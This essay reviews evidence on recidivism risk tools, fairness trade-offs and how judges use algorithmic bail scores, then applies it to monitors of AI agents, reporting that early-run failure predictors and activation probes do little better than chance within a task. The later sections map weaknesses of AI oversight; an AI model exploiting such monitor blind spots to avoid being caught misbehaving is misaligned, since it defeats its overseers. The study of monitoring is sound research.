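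Newer tools perform at about the same level. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested a tool called OxRec on 1,770 people, 43% of whom reoffended violently within two years, and found an AUROC of 0.71. The review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022) found a typical AUROC of 0.74, with logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, performing about as well as more complex methods. Some reported figures may be too high. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) notes that most researchers try several popular algorithms on a dataset and choose the one that performs best. The best score will be partly luck unless they then test that algorithm on new cases.

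### Untrained people against COMPAS

Ordinary people may be able to predict reoffending almost as accurately as these tools. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and gave each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions covered sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions was nearly as accurate as COMPAS.

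The study describes COMPAS as using 137 features. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of these measure a person's needs and aren't used in the risk score. This makes the contrast between 2 features and 137 misleading, but it doesn't explain why two were enough to match a commercial product. Research on equal weights and single-factor formulas suggests that a few good predictors often provide most of the accuracy available, which may explain the result.

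Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. The descriptions contained only the most useful facts, participants got immediate feedback, and the base rate was close to half. To test this, they collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, varying all three conditions. They first repeated the original task and got nearly the same result, then asked about arrests for violence, which were much rarer among the same defendants. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

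| Forecaster | Any new arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own formula | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Without feedback, people predicted far too many violent arrests, even though the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this error. But neither COMPAS nor the researchers' formula was more accurate than predicting that nobody would be violent, so these accuracy percentages can't show whether either could identify the riskier defendants.

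Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and formulas ranked two other groups of offenders by risk. Some participants saw short descriptions, while others also saw ten more risk factors, such as employment and drinking. The extra information improved the formula's rankings but hardly improved people's. In a group of probationers, 9% of whom later went back to prison, the half that people ranked as riskier contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The figure was 74% using the LSI-R and 80% using the researchers' formula.

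The two studies are compatible because people can match a formula when someone has already picked out a few strong predictors and tells them how each case ended. Judges read long files and rarely learn what happened to the people they sentenced, so their situation is closer to the harder conditions. The participants were not judges, but Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools also predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did.

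### When thousands of facts add little

Ten extra facts improved a formula's ranking. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether thousands of facts would improve predictions much more. It used data on ordinary families from a long-running study of several thousand US children and their parents. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

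R² is 0 for a forecaster who predicts the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

The low R² scores don't prove that the eviction forecasts were useless. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that R² values are hard to compare between outcomes with different base rates, and the base rates here ranged from 6% for eviction to 23% for job training. In the imaginary system where a tenth of the episodes carried all the risk, even a forecaster who knew every true risk would have an R² of 0.09, despite an AUROC of about 0.95. The comparison with the simple model is more informative, because it shows how little the teams gained from thousands of additional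 variables and more sophisticated methods.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study in depth. The families' stories suggested sources of unpredictability that may also apply elsewhere. In a task like this one, a parent might lose a job when the child is 12, which no survey at age nine could record. The survey might also omit something important that is already true at age nine, such as a grandparent helping with homework. And a few thousand families are too few to learn how 13,000 variables combine, so a method may mistake chance patterns for real ones. Better questions would reduce only the second problem, and a larger study would reduce only the third. For events that haven't happened yet, a forecaster can only wait and update the prediction.

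### Can a group's rate describe one person?

Some psychologists have argued that risk tools fail for a more basic reason, that statistics about groups provide almost no information about individuals. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke argued this using their card game and data from tools including the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. Of the 116 people in the fifth category, 35% committed violence again. Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the group, but 3% to 91% for an individual in it. They concluded that the margins of error made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

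The wider interval comes from a standard formula for estimating a group's rate, with the number of people changed from 116 to 1 and the observed rate left at 35%. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* rejects this calculation because the observed rate in a sample of one person can only be 0% or 100%. Changing the sample size also doesn't change what the formula estimates, which is the rate of the group that supplied the data.

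Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid, who wrote the commentary, also found the intervals for groups needlessly wide. Hart, Michie and Cooke had analysed each of the nine categories separately and concluded that they represented only three distinct levels of risk. But violence rose steadily from the lowest category to the highest, and when Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve to all nine together, they could distinguish five levels. More data would narrow the intervals further.

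Imrey and Dawid show that researchers who follow each person only once can't learn how much risk varies within a category, no matter how many people they follow. If 60% of people in a category reoffend, everyone may have a 60% risk, or 60% may be certain to reoffend and the rest certain not to. The researchers can't tell these populations apart. For example, the chance that two people chosen at random both reoffend is 36% in either population.

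Repeated observations would separate them, as reruns do for an AI system. Doctors can study recurring conditions such as headaches or seizures this way, and researchers have interviewed 132 mentally ill people weekly about recent violence. But a parole board can't release the same prisoner repeatedly under the same conditions.

Hart, Michie and Cooke were therefore right that a risk category doesn't reveal an individual's own risk. But they were wrong to express this ignorance as an interval, and then to treat the interval's width as a reason to ignore the group's rate. Imrey and Dawid respond to the second mistake by pointing out that the authorities would consider taking precautions if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, even though the outcome would be as unpredictable as a coin flip.

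Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, argues that risk estimates are usually meant to help someone decide what to do. Mossman's example uses nine jars of pennies, with numbers taken from the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Two sisters inherit the jars and bet on whether the next penny drawn will come from the Denver mint, using tickets that pay $1 if it does. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister estimates that 17% of its pennies are from Denver, so she should be willing to buy a ticket at any price below 17 cents. She can't tell which penny will come next, but she would lose money if she ignored the 17% estimate.

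Unlike pennies in a well-mixed jar, prisoners are not interchangeable, and a court usually knows something about a prisoner that the tool ignores. Mossman also accepts that patterns found in one population may not hold in another. Both problems are reasons to look for a better reference group or to test the tool locally, but they don't justify ignoring group data.

### The ProPublica dispute

The best-known argument about COMPAS concerned how its errors differed between black and white defendants. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County with their criminal records over the next two years. Only 20% of those whom COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so, though that is almost twice the 11% base rate that Lin and colleagues give for violent arrests in the same data.

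The finding about race attracted more attention. In its reply to critics, ProPublica explained that about 60% of both black and white defendants with higher-risk scores committed new crimes. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have had a low score.

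COMPAS's developer, then called Northpointe, replied that the scores were fair because a high score meant the same thing for both groups. Other critics said that ProPublica should have counted only high scores, not medium ones, as predictions of reoffending. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the gap in error rates remained large with this stricter cutoff. A strict cutoff is also hard to justify if missing a reoffender is worse than a false alarm, and Chouldechova cites estimates that it is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. Under the rule for acting on an alert, those ratios would justify action at a risk of about 28% and 6% respectively, but the ratios depend on how much someone values a harmless person's freedom.

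Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data wrongly included reoffenders whose cases were too recent for a full two years of follow-up, while leaving out non-reoffenders with equally recent cases. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false-positive and false-negative rates hardly changed, so the central dispute was unaffected. But precision, the share of people scored high who reoffended, falls with the base rate, so COMPAS's high scores were right less often than either side had thought. If the two error rates stayed the same, the correction would reduce a precision of 60% to about 51%.

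### Why the error rates had to differ

Both sides had described COMPAS correctly. Chouldechova showed that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool can't have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate in both. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders that the tool fails to flag, or 1 minus the sensitivity. Rearranging the formula for precision gives

false-positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

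where b is the group's base rate. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, only the first term differs, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of group A and 40% of group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
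| Reoffenders flagged | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 217 | 173 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

In both groups, three-fifths of the people flagged reoffend. But someone who won't reoffend has a 43% chance of being flagged in group A, compared with 29% in group B. In the data Chouldechova analysed, the real reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

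The tool's designers could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging more people in group B. If they raised B's false-positive rate to 43% and kept its miss rate at 35%, the tool would flag 260 people who reoffend and 260 who don't, and its precision in group B would fall to 50%. Flagged people in group B would then have a 50% risk of reoffending, compared with 60% in the other group, which would give a judge a reason to treat the two groups differently.

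If every flagged person receives an extra 12 months in prison, this difference means that people in group A who would not have reoffended serve 5.2 extra months on average, compared with 3.5 for those in group B. If a flag instead leads to help, such as drug treatment or housing, the same difference might benefit group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probability scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

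The reason takes only a little algebra. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so

bx + (1 − b)y = b

y = [b / (1 − b)] × (1 − x)

With a base rate of 50%, y must equal 1 − x, and with a base rate of 40%, it must equal two-thirds of 1 − x. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, so every reoffender must get a score of 100% and everyone else 0%. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone a score equal to the base rate meets all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish people who will reoffend from those who won't.

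The theorem applies to any method of assigning probabilities, including a judge's own estimates, so abandoning the software wouldn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can't all hold, even approximately, unless prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They didn't recommend which condition to give up, because that is a question about values.

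The theorem also doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. The base rates in these data measure arrests, and police may be more likely to arrest people from one group than people from another who behave the same way. A tool can then be perfectly calibrated for arrests while overestimating how much more crime one group commits. Statistical methods can't correct this error without more accurate information about who commits crimes.

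The same arithmetic applies to any two groups with different base rates, including two kinds of task. Suppose an AI agent fails in 1% of database jobs and 0.1% of text-editing jobs, and a monitor has a precision of 50% and a miss rate of 20% for both. Its false-positive rate must then be about 0.8% for database jobs and 0.08% for editing jobs, so it will interrupt harmless database jobs ten times as often as harmless editing jobs. If the developer raised the false-positive rate for editing to 0.8% without catching more failures, only about 9% of the editing alerts would be correct. A single false-positive rate measured across both kinds of job would be inaccurate for each, and it would change whenever customers' mix of jobs changed.

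## Did risk scores improve judges' decisions?

A risk score can predict misconduct better than a judge does and still have little or no effect when a court adopts it. The judge may ignore the score or follow it only for some defendants, or the judge's decision may have little influence on what the defendant does next. Most of the evidence on the effect of giving judges scores comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what terms.

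### What the New York simulation promised

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case for using algorithms in these decisions. They trained a model on the records of New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, then simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main outcome was a missed court date. In the simulation, the city could have reduced missed dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates.

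Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly avoided this problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, since chance largely determined which judge heard a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 900 are all known. Removing the 100 with the highest predicted risk leaves 800, and the researchers can compare their outcomes with those of the strict judge's 800. This comparison requires no guesses about anyone in jail. It puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because its selections are limited to defendants the lenient judge released.

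The headline figures required a stronger assumption because the full simulation released some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar records. This makes the model look better than it is if judges jailed people for valid reasons that the records omit.

Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether such aims or extra information could explain New York judges' decisions, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. This means that some of the gap between judges and the model came from bad predictions. Because the estimate is a minimum, other judges may have made systematic mistakes too.

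The simulation let the model make every decision. Real courts have almost always given judges a score and left the decision to them.

### Kentucky's judges went back to their habits

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson described in The Intercept (2020). More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, too late for a six-month evaluation to detect. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

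The reform also gave many judges a recommendation along with the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Albright separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. Judges had already seen risk scores before June 2011, according to a summary of the study in Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). From that month they also received recommendations, but only for cases below a certain score. Albright could therefore compare cases near the cutoff, where judges had much the same information about risk but received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in these cases.

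Since the predictions had not changed, the judges can't have been responding to better information about risk. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, because a judge who followed a recommendation to release someone can point to it if that person commits a crime, instead of taking all the blame.

Criminal Legal News reports that judges were more likely to override a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if the defendant was black. They treated "moderate" as close to low risk for white defendants but as a warning for black defendants. Selective overrides like these can produce different results for people with the same score and recommendation.

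### Virginia's judges had other goals

Judges in Virginia receive risk scores when they sentence people for felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but that this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

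Incarceration did not fall, which is surprising because reducing it was one of the tool's purposes. Virginia had explicitly instructed that risk assessment should lower prison populations, according to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021).

Age explains part of the result. Young people reoffend more often, so they get higher risk scores, but judges have long given them lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. Virginia's judges continued to show leniency to young defendants with high scores. These decisions look like errors if only later crimes are counted, but a judge who is also supposed to weigh blame may be right to depart from the score, even if the prediction is perfect.

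### Most overrides in one city made things worse

Bail decisions are a better test of whether judges' overrides are accurate, because the law gives judges a narrower goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges were supposed to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, with misconduct defined as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. They saw two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

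A judge can override the algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or only because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who accepted the algorithm's ranking but used a more lenient cutoff would do as well as the algorithm, while one whose overrides changed the ranking would do better or worse, depending on whether the changes were right.

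The researchers still needed to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Here too, chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Without this extrapolation, assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant would allow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to be anything from 0% to 98%.

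With the extrapolation, the estimate was 90%, with a 95% interval that starts at about 78%. On average, judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, though that figure is much less certain, with an interval of roughly 41% to 97%. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues used other methods of extrapolation, counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

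They estimate that if judges had released everyone, 14.7% of those released would have committed misconduct, compared with the actual 15.9%. The rate would have fallen, but the number of people committing misconduct would have risen. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing all 1,000 would have raised that number to about 147. Only about 15 of the 170 detained people would therefore have committed misconduct, a rate of 9%, so the judges had apparently detained people who were less risky than the ones they released. The margin of error on the 14.7% is wide enough that the detained group could also have been slightly riskier, but there is little sign that the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants.

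The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise, so the better judges' results were not just luck. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, but they differed in how they used information it lacked.

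In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their actual decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to specific warnings in the pretrial report. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the current defendant.

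Grove and Meehl had argued that a broken leg justifies an override but that most overrides have weaker reasons, and in 1996 they knew of no study that separated the two kinds. This study comes close. It suggests that a minority of judges noticed facts that mattered, while most added noise. But a court would find it hard to select the better judges in advance, because experience, politics, race and sex didn't predict performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the researchers tested several characteristics and found no other clear link, so this one could be due to chance.

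Public pressure did not make judges use the algorithm better either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

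The studies in Kentucky, Virginia and the mid-Atlantic city relied on natural variation in which judges saw what, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the official deciding bail a printout of the Public Safety Assessment only if the case number was even. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the printout contained the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. Officials mainly chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying.

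*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the official had the printout, compared with 58% when the official didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the group with printouts were accused of a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

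Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high scores missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same either way.

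The second explanation and the small change in decisions together almost account for the result. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases the printout moves 30 people onto cash bail and 30 others off it. If 5% of each group respond to bail, the printout prevents misconduct by one or two people and allows it by one or two others. Even if the score placed all the responsive people in the first group, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points, too little for a trial of this kind to detect.

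### Did the judges or the score decide better?

Crime rates alone don't show whether the decisions became more accurate. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined accuracy in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data from the trial. They call a decision a false negative if a defendant gets a signature bond and then misbehaves, and a false positive if a defendant gets cash bail but would have behaved well without it. Nobody can count the false positives, because nobody knows how the defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it.

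Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and 600 of those without printouts receive a signature bond and behave well, compared with 580 of those with printouts. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If 20 fewer of them received one, about 20 more must have received unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can therefore measure the change in false positives without knowing how many there were in either group.

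They found no significant change in either kind of error. In the 1,891 cases, the printout increased judges' agreement with the recommendation from about 70% to 75.5%. It changed which defendants got cash bail, but the share who got it stayed at about 25%.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that replacing the official with the recommendation would have produced more false positives and, for violent crime, more errors in total. Decisions by a large language model were also worse than the human ones.

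This result is compatible with the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies tested different things. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, more often than officials imposed it. When only 5% of defendants are accused of a new violent crime, almost any rule that imposes cash bail on more people will make more errors. The Dane County result is therefore stronger evidence against the recommended cutoff than against the score's ranking. The two tools also differed, and the one in the mid-Atlantic city had been developed and tested on local defendants.

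The trial may also have understated the printouts' influence, because the same officials decided cases with and without them, and what they learned from the scores may have affected how they judged the other defendants. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices can alter the measured effect. With about 950 people in each group, as in the interim data, and crime rates near 27%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The final analysis covered a longer period and should be more precise, but it could still have missed a small benefit.

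### Does discretion waste the score or correct it?

Supporters of automated decisions can cite the New York simulation and the mid-Atlantic judges. They can argue that the score contains useful information, which judges ignore when they act on habit, recent memory or irrelevant facts. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, while releasing the same number of people, would prevent about 300 offences a year in the mid-Atlantic city.

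Supporters of discretion can cite Dane County, where officials made fewer errors than they would have by following the recommendation, and the 10% of judges who knew what to look for. They can also argue that Virginia's judges were protecting a legitimate principle when they treated young defendants more leniently.

The mid-Atlantic judges can't use this last defence, because they may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results held for several definitions of misconduct. So when the task is narrow prediction and the algorithm has been tested locally, there is a strong case against routinely overriding it. The case is much weaker for sentencing, where judges must weigh more than the risk of reoffending.

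A court could avoid some of the conflict between judges and risk scores by choosing its own release rate and using the score only to decide whom to release. When a tool recommends detention above a certain score, that cutoff determines how many people it recommends detaining. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of those detention recommendations, and some judges may simply have wanted to detain fewer people. Once a court has set its own rate, it could ask judges to record a reason for each exception to the ranking and check whether exceptions made for that reason turned out well.

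### When an alert changes the outcome

A score or alert improves outcomes only if it changes the reviewer's decisions, the changed decisions are better on balance, and the resulting actions can still prevent the harm. This applies both to judges and to people who read alerts about AI agents.

Suppose 100 agent episodes are heading for a serious failure and a monitor flags 90 of them. Reviewers would have stopped 40 of those 90 without the alert. They act on 25 of the other 50, and are in time in 20 cases. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90% but has prevented only 20 failures. If it also flagged the remaining ten, and reviewers would not have caught those themselves, it would prevent just four more, assuming reviewers acted as often and were in time as often. If reviewers instead acted on all 50 alerts for failures they would otherwise have missed, they would prevent 20 more, but they would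 need to do this without also stopping many more harmless episodes.

An AI company has one advantage over a bail court. Cash bail may not change what a defendant does, but pausing an agent before it deletes a database reliably prevents the deletion. This works only if the alert arrives in time.

Reviewers also need to learn whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) points to evidence that people who find out the correct answer after each case become better at judging both their own accuracy and the AI's. Bail judges never learn what the people they detained would have done, but a company can sometimes rerun a stopped episode in an isolated copy of the system and show the reviewer the result.

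The company could also copy Dane County and show reviewers the alerts for a random half of episodes. Withholding alerts about possible disasters would be hard to justify, but the company could instead randomise what an alert contains, such as whether it gives only a score or also recommends an action. Kentucky's judges responded to that difference even though the prediction was the same. They later returned to their old habits, which is a reason to run the comparison for years rather than weeks.

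## Can a bad AI run be foreseen before it goes wrong?

In 2026, several research groups tested whether a monitor can predict failure from only the first part of a *run*, which is one attempt by an agent at one task. Most predicted whether the agent would fail at its task, not whether it would misbehave. A bug fix either passes its tests or doesn't, so researchers have tens of thousands of runs labelled as solved or unsolved, whereas recorded misbehaviour is scarce.

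### Recognising a hard task

Published monitors for predicting which runs will fail often have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that these high scores mostly reflect an ability to identify hard tasks rather than failing runs. They predicted task failure and did not study misbehaviour, but their argument applies to any monitor tested on a mixture of tasks.

Their Django example shows how this happens. A score based only on the task had an AUROC of 0.90 overall but 0.50 within each task. The agent failed the easy task in one of ten attempts and the hard task in nine of ten, so there are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one.

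| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Which run scores higher? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | The failed run | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Neither | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Neither | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | The successful run | 0 |

The credits add up to 90, and 81 of them come from comparing the hard task with the easy one.

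*Pooled AUROC*, which compares runs from all tasks together, is a weighted average:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In the Django example, w is 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99, so the result is again 0.90.

In a real benchmark, w is far smaller. With 250 easy tasks and 250 hard ones like these, the 2,500 failed and 2,500 successful runs would form 6.25 million pairs. Only 4,500 of those pairs would come from the same task, so w would be 0.07%, about the same as in one of the study's own collections. If a monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to a perfect 1 but it got no better at comparing runs of different tasks, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0004.

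Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same formula for language models solving mathematics problems and points out that w is zero when a benchmark has one attempt per problem. In that case, even a high pooled AUROC can't show whether a monitor got any useful information from the attempt.

Measuring within-task AUROC requires repeated attempts at the same task, so Esfandyaridoulabi's team used four public collections that include them. The last column gives the share of model-task pairs with at least one success and one failure.

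| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 22% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 28% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 41% and 35% |

Only the mixed pairs count towards within-task AUROC, because a task with a single outcome has nothing to compare.

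In the SWE-agent collection, the researchers scored each run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. This score uses nothing from the run itself, yet its pooled AUROC was 0.945, slightly above the best published result in their survey (0.941). Similar scores on customer-service tasks had a median AUROC of 0.86, so the problem isn't limited to coding.

When a task is new, a developer has no earlier attempts to predict from, and predicting from the task description is harder. In the two large coding collections, predictors using the text of the bug report and the name of the project had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.60. But in LiveClawBench, predictors using the difficulty level and subject that the benchmark's makers assigned to each task reached 0.83, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that read the runs.

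### What the opening turns reveal

Within a task, the monitors were much less successful. The table shows results for the SWE-agent collection, where the predictors used features such as error messages, repeated actions and the text of the run so far.

| Turns read | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

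In SWE-rebench, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 all the way from two turns to twenty.

Weak predictors could have caused these results, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors that other groups had built. EarlyEval, an early outcome predictor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the agent's first five steps. The researchers also rebuilt a monitor called Automata. Their version matched the published pooled result, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51.

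The model's internal state might contain a warning that its text doesn't. To check this, researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on runs from the fourth collection after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models, where 0.5 is chance. The probes could identify the code repository almost perfectly and could also detect the length of the conversation, which helps in pooled comparisons but not within a task. When the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome, the probes detected it, so the method worked.

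These results show that any early signal is weak, but not that there is none. For Laguna-XS.2, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed information that the model encodes nonlinearly.

Bulut found much the same for mathematics. An earlier study had reported that a probe could predict from the first four tokens, or word fragments, whether a model's answer would be correct. Bulut's reconstruction of that probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.85 but only 0.50 among answers to the same problem. A score based on the problem's difficulty alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.87 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1. Bulut later designed a probe to compare answers to the same problem, and it picked up a small signal, mostly in three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

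### Later in the run, and with weaker models

Predictions for the SWE-agent runs improve with each additional turn, but short runs drop out, and the remaining ones could be easier to predict. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore followed the same 63,657 runs, all at least ten turns long, from the start. Within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten, so the longer record does improve prediction.

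Failures were also easier to predict for weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between a model's ability and its within-task AUROC was −0.66. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.83, while the two strongest had 0.44 and 0.49. The figures for individual models are rough, because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, about 60 per model. But the Llama 3 models showed the same trend, with 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest after ten turns. These models are all far weaker than current agents, so even an AUROC of 0.65 after twenty turns may be too optimistic for current agents.

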